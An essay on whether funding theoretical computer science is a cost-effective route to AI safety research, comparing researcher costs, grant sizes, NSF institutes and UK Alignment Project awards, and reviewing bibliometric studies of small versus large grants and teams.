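# The case for funding theoretical computer science as AI safety research

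## What the argument for funding computer science theory says

Theoretical computer science is the mathematical study of what computers can and cannot compute, learn, verify or keep secret, and of how much time, data or communication these tasks require. Theorists prove, for example, that a fast method exists for solving a problem or that no such method can exist. Their best-known practical success is public-key cryptography, which protects most internet traffic and relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. AI safety researchers look for ways to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Much of their work concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including in situations those people cannot check.

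Part of the case for paying theorists to work on AI safety is that they need little beyond salaries, so a dollar spent on them should buy more safety research than a dollar spent on a large interdisciplinary initiative. Such an initiative is a centre, institute or programme that pays many investigators from several disciplines out of one award, typically of several million dollars or more. Whether funding theorists does buy more safety research depends on what they work on, what they would have done without the money, and whether anyone uses the results.

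In the 1980s, theorists asked whether a weak checker could force a strong, untrusted adviser to tell the truth, and this question shows the link between proofs and AI most clearly. Suppose a colour-blind checker holds two balls that look identical to him, and the adviser claims that one is red and the other green. The checker puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. An adviser who sees two colours can answer correctly every time, while one who invented the difference has to guess and has about a one in a million chance of being right twenty times in a row. After twenty correct answers, the checker can be nearly certain that the colours differ, even though he cannot see the difference himself.

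Theorists turned such games into general results. One of the most celebrated, IP = PSPACE, implies that a checker with modest computing time that can ask random questions can verify the answer to any problem a computer could solve with a modest amount of memory, even if finding the answer would take astronomically long. ("Modest" means growing no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.) People who supervise AI systems more capable than themselves are in the checker's position. Researchers call methods for supervising such systems scalable oversight. In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge.

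OpenAI's alignment team had this parallel in mind when it recruited Scott Aaronson, a theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, in 2022. Aaronson recalled in his October 2025 talk *Theory and AI Alignment* that the team wanted to know whether theorems like IP = PSPACE could show how a person, or a primitive AI, might get the truth out of a far stronger system. He added that the theorems apply only to claims already stated mathematically, and that nobody knows how to state "this AI will do what I want" that way. He suspects that this step is most of the problem.

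### Five premises and their sources

Nobody appears to have published the funding argument in full. Pieced together from what researchers and funders have written and said, it has five premises:

1. Theorists are cheap. A given sum pays for more researcher-years of theory than of research that needs engineers and hardware. (A researcher-year is one person working full time on research for one year.)
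2. Many theorists are available who do not yet work on safety and would do so if someone paid them.
3. Some of the problems they know how to attack matter for safety.
4. Few others fund this work, so a grant has a large counterfactual effect: the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it.
5. AI developers, or the people who regulate them, would use the results.

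People believed that AI safety needs theorists before they believed that funding theorists is good value for money. Paul Christiano, a former student of Aaronson's, explained in *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session in the spring of 2021, that he had left OpenAI largely to work on conceptual and theoretical questions. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit in Berkeley. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), a charitable fund's list of grants, includes $60,000 for Adam Shimi, who wanted a year to move from theoretical computer science into AI research. The grant is early evidence that some theorists will change fields, but it is little evidence of what theorems can do for AI safety.

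The main argument for theory's relevance is that "we tried it and it worked" is no longer good enough where safety is the concern. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made this point to Aaronson at OpenAI in 2022. A method supported only by experiments may fail on the first system more capable than those tested. Aaronson used Sutskever's point to answer a question raised under a 2025 blog post announcing a grant for a theory-and-alignment group. A reader had asked whether a theory of alignment could work without a theory of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems, which theorists still largely cannot explain. In *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*, Aaronson broadened this to ask why alignment should be any different from AI's capabilities, which experiment had driven. He still expects theory to play a smaller part than experiment.

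Another reader, Mostafa Touny, was not satisfied, and worried that theorists were reshaping their work to make it look important next to practitioners' successes. Aaronson answered that theorists had built the foundations of modern cryptography, so alignment was worth a try, and that he had never been much of a software engineer anyway. That second point is a good reason for Aaronson to do theory but a weaker reason for a funder to support it, since the funder could pay an engineer instead.

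The claim about cost has very little published support. Its plainest statement is two sentences in a comment that Geoffrey Miller posted on 7 July 2023 under David Manheim's *A Defense of Work on Mathematical AI Safety* (2023). Miller called mathematical alignment work "probably extremely cheap" compared with technical work that needs skilled programming and computing resources, and said that mathematical evolutionary theory similarly costs far less than evolutionary genomics. He gave no figures and did not mention large interdisciplinary programmes. Manheim's post defends the mathematical study of idealised agents, a narrower tradition than theoretical computer science. He also argues that the people likely to contribute to mathematical safety work are not all equally suited to machine-learning research, so paying them does not simply take staff from elsewhere.

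There seems to be no fuller published version of the researchers-per-dollar claim. Some funders take the opposite approach. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, for example, emphasizes substantial computing power, multidisciplinary expertise and time.

The UK government took up the idea of recruiting theorists in July 2025, when its AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body, launched a fund called the Alignment Project. AISI's chief scientist at the time, Geoffrey Irving, had worked on alignment at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (2025), a message to a forum for users of the proof-checking program Lean, Irving wrote that a core theme was to increase the number of experts in complexity theory and other theoretical areas who work on safety, including newcomers.

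Irving gave his reasons in a keynote that October, which Edmund Lau and colleagues wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. He estimated that all alignment research to date amounts to a few thousand person-years, most of it spent on a handful of approaches. In theoretical computer science, a single idea has sometimes made a hopeless problem easy, and alignment may hold more such ideas than a mature field because few people have studied it, and from few angles. The argument also applies to other disciplines, and Irving wanted to bring in economists, physicists and cognitive scientists as well. He acknowledged that all of these bets might fail.

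The claim that theory is neglected is harder to support now than when Miller wrote. AISI said when it launched the Alignment Project that it had deliberately picked areas that the AI safety community "currently underrates". According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the fund has since awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects across many disciplines, with backers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Theory therefore has more funders than before, but this may not last, because AISI thinks it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

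Irving said in a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that AI companies do hardly any theory themselves. By then he had left AISI to co-found Resolution, a research organisation that is betting heavily on theory. He thinks the companies have learned from decades of machine learning that experiments work. If he is right, funding theory would support work they neglect. But companies that have seen so little need for theorems in their own work may not want anyone else's, in which case the results would go unused. Irving hopes to overcome this in stages. A theorist would find an obstacle to a training method on paper, show by proof or small experiment that one algorithm fails on it and another succeeds, and advise the companies which to scale up. The experiments would need engineers and hardware, which would reduce the saving that made theory attractive.

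### Benefit per dollar as a product

A funder can test the premises together by multiplying:

benefit per dollar = researcher-years per dollar × share of that work that is additional and on safety problems × chance of a useful result per researcher-year × chance of use × reduction in risk if used

Researcher-years per dollar is one divided by the full cost of a researcher's year, including overheads and computing. The share that is additional and on safety problems excludes work the researcher would have done without the grant and work that has no bearing on safety. A useful result may be a working method or a proof that no such method exists, since Irving counts evidence that alignment is hard as a gain for policy. The chance of use is the chance that a developer, a regulator or another researcher acts on the result. The reduction in risk is how much less likely serious harm becomes once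 they do.

Problems also differ in relevance, meaning how much an hour of work on one contributes to safety compared with an hour on a reference problem. A funder can account for this by weighting the second factor by relevance.

A disadvantage in one factor can cancel a large advantage in another. Suppose a theorist's year costs a third of an experimenter's, so a dollar buys three times as much of the theorist's time. If only a third as much of the theorist's work is additional and on safety, the two grants are worth the same per dollar. If developers are also half as likely to use a theorem as an experimental finding, the theory grant is worth half as much per dollar as the experimental one.

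The factors are also not independent. Theorists on a university salary may cost a funder the least, and a grant may also change their work the least. Multiplying the average number of researcher-years per dollar by the average additional share would then give too high an answer. Irving's hope of a few transforming ideas makes the estimate difficult for another reason. If most researcher-years yield nothing and one in many thousands changes the field, the whole estimate depends on a frequency too low for anyone to have measured.

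The availability of theorists is treated as determining how quickly the other factors fall as the budget grows, not as a separate factor. They fall because a funder who has hired the keenest theorists must then hire people with less interest or less suitable training.

The last factor can be negative if a result makes AI systems more capable without making them safer. Manheim considers mathematical work among the least likely to do this. One commenter was less sure, and asked how anyone could tell in advance whether a study would show the limits of planning methods or help people build better planners.

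*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* provides a precedent for the first part of the calculation. It compares training schemes by the counterfactual "quality-adjusted research years" they add per $1 million, against a baseline of paying a talented scientist for one year or a doctoral student for five. This covers roughly the first two factors. The funder still has to estimate the chance of a useful result, the chance that it gets used and the reduction in risk, which are the factors in dispute for theory.

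### Which parts of theory

In the 2021 session someone asked Christiano which part of theoretical computer science would be most useful for alignment. He replied that learning theory, the study of how much data and computation a system needs before what it has learned applies to new cases, "definitely seems most relevant". He gave no reasons, and he recommended other areas mainly as practice. He thought any field in which people design and analyse algorithms would help, particularly where the definitions are fuzzy, but with much less benefit for the effort. His examples were cryptography, online algorithms (which must act before receiving all their input) and algorithmic game theory (the study of computation among parties with competing interests).

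Aaronson has a wider list of places where theorems might contribute directly:

- interpretability, or working out what a neural network computes by looking inside it;
- backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a secret input sets off;
- watermarks that identify AI-written text;
- scalable oversight and debate;
- out-of-distribution generalisation, meaning how a trained model behaves on inputs unlike those it was trained on.

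He regards alignment as a case of out-of-distribution generalisation. Any model a reputable company releases will have behaved well in testing, and the open question is how it will behave after release.

The longest list is the one in UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, which has eleven areas. AISI arranged them roughly from most theoretical to most empirical:

1. Information theory and cryptography
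2. Computational complexity theory
3. Economic theory and game theory
4. Probabilistic methods
5. Learning theory
6. Evaluation and guarantees in reinforcement learning (training by reward)
7. Cognitive science
8. Interpretability
9. Benchmark design and evaluation
10. Methods for post-training and elicitation (adjusting a model after its main training, and drawing out what it can do)
11. AI control (preventing harm from a system even if it attempts some)

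The Alignment Project invites work in complexity theory on when a weaker supervisor can safely oversee a stronger system, when that is provably impossible, and how large the errors can be. It also includes heuristic arguments under this heading, which Christiano's centre specialises in. These are checkable but non-rigorous explanations of why a computation behaves as it does, and new information can overturn them. UK AISI hopes to use learning theory to forecast when a model is likely to develop a tendency to scheme, before a training run goes wrong. Some theorists instead aim for an asymptotic guarantee, a theorem that failure becomes as rare as wanted with enough training time, data or another resource.

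All three proposals include learning theory and cryptography, if Aaronson's interest in generalisation counts as learning theory. But Christiano recommended cryptography mainly as practice, so learning theory has the stronger backing, and Resolution has also adopted learning theory. Christiano's answer leaves out complexity theory, which supplied the example of the checker and the adviser. AISI's list gives little support to anyone who treats theory and interdisciplinary research as rivals. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* describes substantial breakthroughs in alignment as "an interdisciplinary effort", and the institute funds theorists as part of it.

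## What a year of theory research costs

Funding a theorist at a university for a year means paying their salary, some travel, a little computing and, for a student, tuition. The university adds overhead, a percentage for buildings and administration. An experimenter has the same kinds of costs but a larger computing bill, so the saving from choosing theory depends on the size of that bill relative to the other costs. The saving also depends on the employer, because technology companies and some non-profits pay researchers several times what a university pays someone with a new doctorate.

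### Students, postdocs and professors

The United States has no official pay scale for theoretical computer scientists, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, publishes what it pays its trainees, and these rates make a reasonable floor. *Ruth L. Kirschstein National Research Service Award (NRSA) Stipends* (NIH, 2026) lists a stipend of $29,364 a year for a doctoral student. NIH adds 60 per cent of tuition, up to $16,000, and usually $4,750 for health insurance and other expenses. The total is at most $50,114.

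NIH's tuition payment reaches its $16,000 limit at a university that charges about $26,667, which leaves $10,667 for someone else to pay. A grant that covered all the tuition would cost $60,781 in total. For a student who works as a research assistant, NIH pays at most $63,480 towards the whole pay package. A funder can therefore expect an American doctoral student to cost roughly $50,000 to $63,000 a year before overhead.

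A postdoc, a researcher with a doctorate on a short contract, costs more. NIH pays $63,480 to a new postdoc and $77,076 to one with seven or more years' experience. It usually allows another $12,400 for insurance and expenses, which brings the totals to $75,880 and $89,476.

US universities usually pay professors for nine months of the year, and professors can draw pay from grants for part of the summer. Suppose a professor earns $180,000 for the nine months. Each summer month then costs a grant $20,000, or $40,000 for two. That is an annual rate of $240,000, nearly five times the cost of a student. The university pays for any research the professor does in term time, though, and the funder may benefit from that too. British universities generally pay academics all year round, so a British grant pays for a share of the professor's time instead.

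Doctoral students cost less in Britain. *Guidance for training grant holders*, from the national research funder UKRI, sets a minimum stipend of £21,805 and a university fee of £5,238 for 2026 to 2027, for a total of £27,043. The minimum stipend in London is £23,805, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI increases minimum stipends for PhD students*, so the total there is £29,043.

The standard British student costs about $36,000 a year at $1.34 to the pound, 28 per cent less than the American one before overhead. The exchange rate comes from OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project, which OpenAI announced as $7.5 million and the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives as £5.6 million. But British students are becoming more expensive. UKRI raised its minimum stipend by 40 per cent between 2021/22 and 2026/27. A four-year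 doctorate costs £108,000 at current rates, or £117,000 if the stipend and fee both rise by 5 per cent a year.

Overhead varies with the funder as well as the university. In 2023, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the academic computer science in the United States, offered to share the cost of new institutes for AI in astronomy with the Simons Foundation, a private funder of mathematics and science. NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2023) required applicants to prepare half of each budget by NSF's rules and half by those of Simons, which has its own overhead policy. A university could therefore charge two different overhead rates within one institute.

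The table below gives the annual cost of American researchers with overhead at 15 and 50 per cent. Both rates are assumptions, as is the $5,000 that each student and postdoc gets for travel and computing. The figures include no overhead on tuition, in line with US federal practice.

| Researcher | Before overhead and the extra $5,000 | With 15% overhead | With 50% overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student | $50,000 | $61,000 | $75,000 |
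| New postdoc | $76,000 | $93,000 | $121,000 |
| Experienced postdoc | $89,000 | $109,000 | $142,000 |
| Professor's summer pay, as an annual rate | $240,000 | $276,000 | $360,000 |

The higher overhead rate makes a new postdoc 30 per cent more expensive. Hiring that postdoc instead of a student costs 62 per cent more when overhead is 50 per cent.

Good theorists probably cost more than these figures suggest. NIH set its rates for biomedical trainees, and someone with a new PhD in computer science can often earn far more in industry. If a university raises a postdoc's pay by $10,000 to compete, the grant grows by $15,000 at 50 per cent overhead.

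### What recent awards would pay for

The best-known grant for theory applied to alignment went to Aaronson's group at the University of Texas at Austin. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended it. Good Ventures, a foundation that pays for grants on Open Philanthropy's advice, lists it as $1.65 million over three years, or $550,000 a year.

Aaronson already had two doctoral students and several undergraduates working on the subject when he announced the grant. On the assumptions above, paying for the two students and two months of his summer salary would cost about $209,000 a year, including overhead at 50 per cent. That would leave most of the money for recruitment. He advertised for postdocs to start as early as August 2025, and in his later talk he was looking for more doctoral students and for one or more postdocs to start in autumn 2026.

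No full headcount for the group seems to be public, but the prices in the table give an idea of its possible size. At 50 per cent overhead, $550,000 a year would cover the professor's two months, two new postdocs and three students, with about $23,000 to spare. At 15 per cent, it would cover two more students. Counting the professor as a sixth of a researcher, the whole award works out at $106,000 per researcher-year with the higher overhead and $77,000 with the lower.

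Individual theorists can get by on much less. Open Philanthropy recommended $153,820 for Stanford professor Clark Barrett and one student, Scott Viteri, to work on alignment. That would fund a student for about two years at 50 per cent overhead.

Dividing the Alignment Project's £27 million by 60 projects gives an average grant of £450,000, or about $600,000. UK AISI's website for the fund describes the £27 million as awarded, but UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* calls it the total available, with a second round of applications still to come. If UK AISI kept some of the money for that round, the average for the first 60 projects would be lower.

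The average also covers very different kinds of work. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives could help control AI systems, work that may need little funding beyond salaries. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford need computing power because they will test a new way of training AI models at a scale large enough to be informative. The UK government says the fund gives its researchers access to computers, so the cash grants do not cover the full cost of the projects.

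The amount of research £450,000 buys depends heavily on the country. At UKRI's minimum rates, it would support four British students for four years each, or sixteen student-years. In the United States, it would pay for twelve student-years before overhead, or about eight with overhead at 50 per cent.

CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that belongs to the same coalition, is funding four projects at $165,000 each for one year, with a possible second. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) does not name the currency, but it is presumably the Canadian dollar. At about 73 US cents to the Canadian dollar, each project gets around US$120,000 a year, which is what one new American postdoc costs at 50 per cent overhead. The projects draw on game theory, statistics and physics, and CIFAR also provides computing and expert support. The four grants come to $660,000 in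 the first year, so extensions or computing may account for the rest of the $1 million in the headline.

Ordinary government grants for theory are in the same range. NSF's *Future Computing Research (Future CoRe)* (2025) covers the theory of algorithms and computational complexity along with ten other areas of computing. A typical project receives $150,000 to $250,000 a year for three to four years, and none may exceed $1 million in total. NSF planned to spend up to $280 million a year on 400 to 600 awards, an average of $467,000 to $700,000 per award. At 50 per cent overhead, $200,000 a year pays for one new postdoc and one student, leaving about $4,000 and no summer salary for the professor.

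### One institute or twenty small grants

NSF also funds much larger research efforts through its National AI Research Institutes. Its 2023 call for proposals offered each new institute $16 million to $20 million over four to five years, an average of $4 million a year. One institute, the Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning (IFML), is based on Aaronson's campus. According to UT Austin's *UT Expands Research on AI Accuracy and Reliability to Support Breakthroughs* (2025), NSF renewed the institute's funding at $20 million over five years.

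An institute's $4 million a year would pay for twenty small grants of $200,000 a year, each supporting a postdoc and a student. That would fund forty researchers at $100,000 each a year, or 200 researcher-years over five years for $20 million. Since NSF's small grants run for at most four years, a funder could instead spend the $20 million on twenty-five four-year grants of $800,000.

| Award | Amount a year | Number that would cost as much as one institute |
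|---|---|---|
| CIFAR project | about US$120,000 | 33 |
| Typical NSF computing grant | $200,000 | 20 |
| Theory group at UT Austin | $550,000 | 7 |
| NSF AI institute | $4 million | 1 |

The table omits the Alignment Project because its average grant can't be converted to an annual figure without knowing how long the projects last. About 33 of its average grants would equal the total cost of one $20 million institute.

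An institute with forty full-time researchers would cost the same per person as the small grants. UT Austin lists eleven institutions whose researchers belong to IFML, including Stanford, Microsoft Research and Wichita State University, but does not say how many people the money supports. Forty would average fewer than four per institution. Even a published list of members would not show how many full-time posts the money pays for, because professors and students often divide their time among several grants. An institute with a hundred members could be paying for only thirty full-time posts.

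An institute also spends part of its budget on things other than research. Klivans, Dimakis and colleagues explain in *Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning (IFML)* that NSF requires IFML to serve as a meeting point for other centres with similar interests. IFML's members also helped develop courses for an online master's degree in AI. NSF also funds a hub that connects the institutes, NSF AIVO (2025), which shared a $100 million investment with five institutes.

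Suppose an institute spends a quarter of its money on teaching, coordination and outreach. The remaining $3 million a year would pay for thirty researchers on the same terms as the small grants, so the institute would cost $133,000 per researcher-year instead of $100,000. For the same money, small grants would buy a third more research time. The advantage is real but not enormous, because both kinds of grant mostly pay for postdocs and students at universities. The gap would widen if the institute also bought expensive equipment, and shrink if it spent less on non-research work.

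Small grants take more effort to choose. If a foundation accepts one proposal in ten and spends $2,000 reviewing each, it must spend $500,000 reviewing 250 proposals to make twenty-five grants. That is 2.5 per cent of $20 million, too little to offset a one-third advantage. A small foundation might still struggle to find enough qualified reviewers.

IFML also shows that a large institute can do theory. Its leaders justify their work partly by citing fast algorithms for linear programming, a method of finding the best plan under constraints. These algorithms began as theoretical results and came to influence nearly all of optimisation. UT Austin expects the renewed funding to support work on the robustness and interpretability of deep networks, which could matter for safety. But the institute also works on medical imaging and protein engineering, so a funder interested only in safety would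 pay for a lot of unrelated research, and each researcher-year on safety could cost several times the average.

### Comparison with experimental safety research

The computing power needed for experiments on AI systems varies greatly between projects. A postdoc who studies small models may need very little, while one who trains large models may spend more on computing than on everything else. Schmidt Sciences, which emphasizes computing power, has a larger tier of awards, from $1 million to $5 million or more.

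Suppose a university hires two new postdocs on the same pay, one for theory and one for experiments, and the experimenter needs $50,000 a year of additional computing. If the university charges 50 per cent overhead, including on computing, the theorist costs $121,000 a year and the experimenter $196,000. The same budget would then fund about 60 per cent more years of a theorist's work than of an experimenter's.

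The gap looks much larger if the experimenter works outside a university, but most of the difference comes from the salary. A non-profit might pay an engineer $250,000, plus 25 per cent for benefits and $100,000 for computing. The total of $412,500 a year would pay for more than three theory postdocs. A theorist hired on the same terms as the engineer would cost the non-profit $312,500, about a quarter less.

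Some theorists work outside universities, for example at Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC). *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers* advertised for people to help design ways of training AI systems to report honestly what they believe. ARC also hosts graduate students and postdocs, typically for ten weeks, or about a fifth of a researcher-year each. Aaronson shared one of its invitations on his blog. A visit of that length might be a cheap way to find out whether a theorist suits the work, but ARC may still have to compete with industry for those it wants to keep.

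A threefold saving is therefore plausible if a funder chooses a university postdoc over a well-paid engineer. If both people are on the same pay scale, it is plausible only when the experiments need a lot of computing. In the university example, computing would have to cost about $160,000 a year before overhead for the experimenter to cost three times as much as the theorist.

Costs can vary even more among theorists. A British doctoral student on the minimum stipend costs about $36,000 a year, while an American professor's summer pay, with overhead at 50 per cent, comes to $360,000 at an annual rate. A funder could therefore save more by looking for students in cheaper countries than by switching from experiments to theory, provided the students have good supervisors.

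### What the price per researcher does not measure

Counting in researcher-years treats a first-year student and a leading professor as equal. At 50 per cent overhead, a year of the professor's time at summer rates costs as much as 4.8 student-years. If the professor would get more done in that year than five students would, funding the professor is better value.

Students also need supervision, so the two are not true alternatives. In the estimates for Aaronson's group, the grant pays for two months of the professor's time and the university covers the rest. A funder who hired students at an institution with no suitable supervisor would have to pay for one as well. If one full-time supervisor cost $360,000 a year and looked after five students at $75,000 each, the six people would cost $735,000 a year, or $122,500 per researcher-year, which is more than a new postdoc costs.

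A doctorate also lasts longer than many grants. NIH supports doctoral trainees for up to five years, while the award to UT Austin runs for three. If a student joins at the start and takes five years to finish, someone else has to pay for the last two years, which are likely to be the most productive. A funder who promised all five years at $75,000 a year would need $375,000 per student instead of $225,000.

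Better results can make up for a higher price. The institute's researchers would be as cost-effective as those on small grants if each one's useful output were a third higher, perhaps because they had better collaborators or data. The university experimenter would have to be 62 per cent more productive than the theorist to be as cost-effective.

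## Whether small grants produce more than large collaborative programmes

A large institute tends to cost more per researcher-year than a set of small grants, so it has to do better research to be worth the money. Nobody seems to have measured whether institutes do better research in AI safety. Researchers have compared grants of different sizes in other fields, mostly biology and medicine, by counting the papers that followed and their citations.

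### Giving one researcher more money

Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, examined 374 Canadian university researchers who won government grants in the same year, and fitted a curve in which output is proportional to funding raised to a power, *b*. Doubling a grant doubles output if *b* is 1, but raises it by less if *b* is below 1. Splitting a grant equally between two similar researchers multiplies the total output by 2^(1−*b*). The table applies this formula to the study's results.

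| Field | Researchers | *b* for papers | Effect of splitting on papers | *b* for citations | Effect of splitting on citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal biology | 126 | 0.40 | 52% more | 0.76 | 18% more |
| Chemistry | 109 | 0.84 | 12% more | 1.14 | 9% fewer |
| Ecology and evolution | 139 | 0.39 | 53% more | 0.73 | 21% more |

Splitting funding into smaller grants clearly seems to produce more papers in the two biological fields. The evidence is weaker for citations, because none of the three values of *b* differs enough from 1 to rule out chance.

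A funder who hopes for one great discovery may care more about the best paper than about total output. Fortin and Currie estimated that the most-cited paper from one researcher with a large grant got 14 per cent fewer citations, on average, than the most-cited paper from two researchers with half as much money each. Researchers differ so much that the better of two tends to outperform one with twice the funding. Funding explained at most 28 per cent of the variation in output, and researchers whose grants later grew did not become more productive on average.

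American medical research shows a similar pattern at higher levels of funding. The National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), part of NIH, compared 2,938 of its investigators in 2010. NIGMS's *Scientific Productivity* reports that the typical number of papers rose with funding until about $700,000 a year before overhead, then stopped rising. The correlation between money and papers was only 0.14, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

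Wahls (2018), in *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding*, drew on later NIH studies that put the best level of funding at about $400,000 a year per investigator, including overhead. An extra dollar produced only 25 to 40 per cent as much at $200,000 or $800,000 as at $400,000. An investigator's first standard grant yielded about five papers, and a third grant of the same size added about one. Wahls therefore wanted NIH to set both a minimum and a maximum for each investigator's funding.

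These figures are all per investigator, and an institute has many. If ten professors share $4 million a year, each has $400,000, the level Wahls recommends. So evidence against giving one laboratory a third grant is not evidence against funding institutes. Marginal Revolution's *Is NIH funding seeing diminishing returns?* (2018) quotes a study that also found falling returns for whole institutions, each receiving $3 million to $440 million a year. But a university with hundreds of unrelated grants is a poor model of a programme with a common aim.

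Comparing researchers who have different amounts of funding is also flawed, as Carl Bergstrom of the University of Washington explained in 2017 in Calling Bullshit's *The NIH's "Rule of 21"*. Review panels try to give more money to better researchers. If they succeed even slightly, researchers with small grants are less able on average than those with large ones, and those with no grant are less able still. Moving money from the best-funded researchers to the least-funded would then increase output by less than the curve predicts, and might reduce it.

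Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, came closer to measuring what a grant changes because they had data on both successful and unsuccessful applicants for standard NIH research grants from 1980 to 2000. They estimated that a grant of about $1.7 million produced only one additional paper over five years, an increase of 7 per cent. An earlier version of their paper estimated that a postdoctoral fellowship also added about one paper, an increase of 20 per cent. Fellowships cost far less than these grants, so this is some of the better evidence for small awards to junior researchers.

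Jacob and Lefgren thought competition between funders was part of the explanation, since a good researcher whom NIH turns down can often find money elsewhere. Theorists may be in the same position. A professor who fails to get a safety grant will probably go on proving theorems, so the grant mainly affects what the theorems are about, which a count of papers would not show.

NIH returned to the question this year with its *Proposal to Cap the Number of Simultaneous Research Project Grants* (2026), which would limit each investigator to two, three or four grants at a time. A limit of two would free $3.53 billion, or 13.3 per cent of the available money, for other investigators. Of nearly 3,300 responses, 40 per cent opposed a cap and 27 per cent supported one, according to NIH's *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026). NIH had not made a decision when it published those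 figures in August.

Good Science Project's *Should We Limit the Number of Grants Per Researcher?* objects that the evidence for a cap is only correlational, and suggests an experiment. NIH would randomly assign proposals to two tracks, one favouring researchers with at most one grant, and compare the results. An AI safety funder could run a smaller version, though with a few dozen grants it might wait a long time for a clear answer.

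### Small and large teams

The best-known argument for small groups is that they more often disrupt existing ideas, while large teams tend to develop them. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) found this pattern in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, which analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, James Evans advised funders to act like venture capitalists and back many small, largely disconnected efforts, most of which will fail.

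The finding depends on a score called the disruption index, which treats a paper as disruptive if later papers cite it without citing the older work it built on. The score is (*A* − *B*) / (*A* + *B* + *C*), where *A* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *B* is the number that cite both, and *C* is the number that cite only the references. It ranges from −1 to 1.

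Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 4 and *C* is 6, so the score is 0.3. If the paper had listed one more reference, and three of the ten papers in group *A* also cited that reference, those three would move to group *B* and the score would drop to zero, even though the discovery is the same. Larger teams list more references, so their papers may score lower on the index because of how they cite.

Researchers have argued about this for the past two years. In *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, Lin, Li and Wu (2025) adjusted for the number of references and still found that small teams were more disruptive when citations were counted for at least ten years. With a five-year window, large teams were more disruptive. They concluded that small teams' best work often takes a decade or more to gain recognition. In *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, Leibel and Bornmann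 (2025) ran the comparison under many defensible sets of assumptions. They also found small teams more disruptive, but doubted that such a small difference mattered in practice.

Huang and Xie (2026) found the opposite in 47 million papers, in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*. They randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of single authors. The disruption score then rose with team size, whether they counted citations for two years or thirty. They also designed a score that compares a paper with each of its references separately and averages the results. This score rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

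Huang and Xie's score is much better than the old index at identifying work that experts admire. Given a computer science paper that won a test-of-time award and an ordinary paper, it ranks the winner higher 94 per cent of the time, while the old index does little better than chance. But a paper can also score highly by collecting far more citations than the work it cites, and large teams' papers tend to collect more. Some of the difference may therefore be due to popularity. Huang and Xie do not claim that adding authors makes a paper more disruptive.

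A funder should give this dispute little weight, because the differences are small, their direction depends on the method, and the teams studied are groups of co-authors rather than institutes. The sociologist John Walsh noted in The Conversation that the 2019 effect appears between one author and ten. An institute with forty researchers may publish only papers with two or three authors.

### Collaborations across universities and disciplines

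Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler studied projects more like institutes. In the smaller of two studies, summarised in NESCent's *Selected Papers on The Science of Science*, they surveyed 62 collaborations that NSF had funded in 1998 and 1999. Projects with lead researchers from more disciplines reported as many good outcomes as the others, but those spread over more universities were less well coordinated and reported fewer. Meeting in person helped only slightly. *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations* (Cummings and Kiesler, 2007), which covers 491 collaborations, found that success depended on coordination, especially on dividing tasks clearly and passing on knowledge.

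These outcomes are self-reported, but they suggest that distance between collaborators does more harm than mixing subjects, which is the usual complaint about large interdisciplinary initiatives. An institute spread over eleven institutions, like IFML, would therefore be at greater risk than one that puts computer scientists and economists in the same building.

Some large collaborations do very well. *The NIH BRAIN Initiative's impacts in systems and computational neuroscience* (Bader, Bingham and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by NIH staff, assesses ten years of the initiative, which funds both large teams and single laboratories. The paper reports the following for the initiative's five-year awards and for ordinary NIH neuroscience grants.

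| Award | Number of awards | Papers per $1 million (median) | Citations per $1 million (median) | Citations per paper relative to similar papers (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRAIN large team | 22 | 2 | 195 | 2.6 |
| BRAIN single laboratory | 137 | 2 | 14 | 1.7 |
| Ordinary NIH grant | 127 | 5 | 117 | 1.1 |

The large teams typically received $2.9 million a year and the single laboratories $0.6 million. Per dollar, the two published about the same number of papers, but the teams received fourteen times as many citations. That gap is probably misleading, because some projects were still running and the papers had not all had the same time to collect citations. In the last column, which compares each paper with others on its topic from the same year, the teams' advantage is about 50 per cent. Ordinary grants produced more than twice as many papers per dollar as either, so a funder's choice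 would depend on whether it counted papers or citations.

BRAIN's large awards were meant for research that no single laboratory could do. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) describes other benefits that centres can offer, such as expensive shared facilities and networks through which scientists learn of one another's results. The federation of biology societies supports an NIH limit of three grants per person but asks for an exemption for shared infrastructure (FASEB, 2026).

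An engineer might be the most useful resource for theorists to share. A $200,000 grant leaves almost no money to hire someone to test a theorem on a real model. If an engineer costs $312,500 a year with benefits, twenty groups on such grants could share one for about $16,000 each. They could also share a computing account and a training course for new students.

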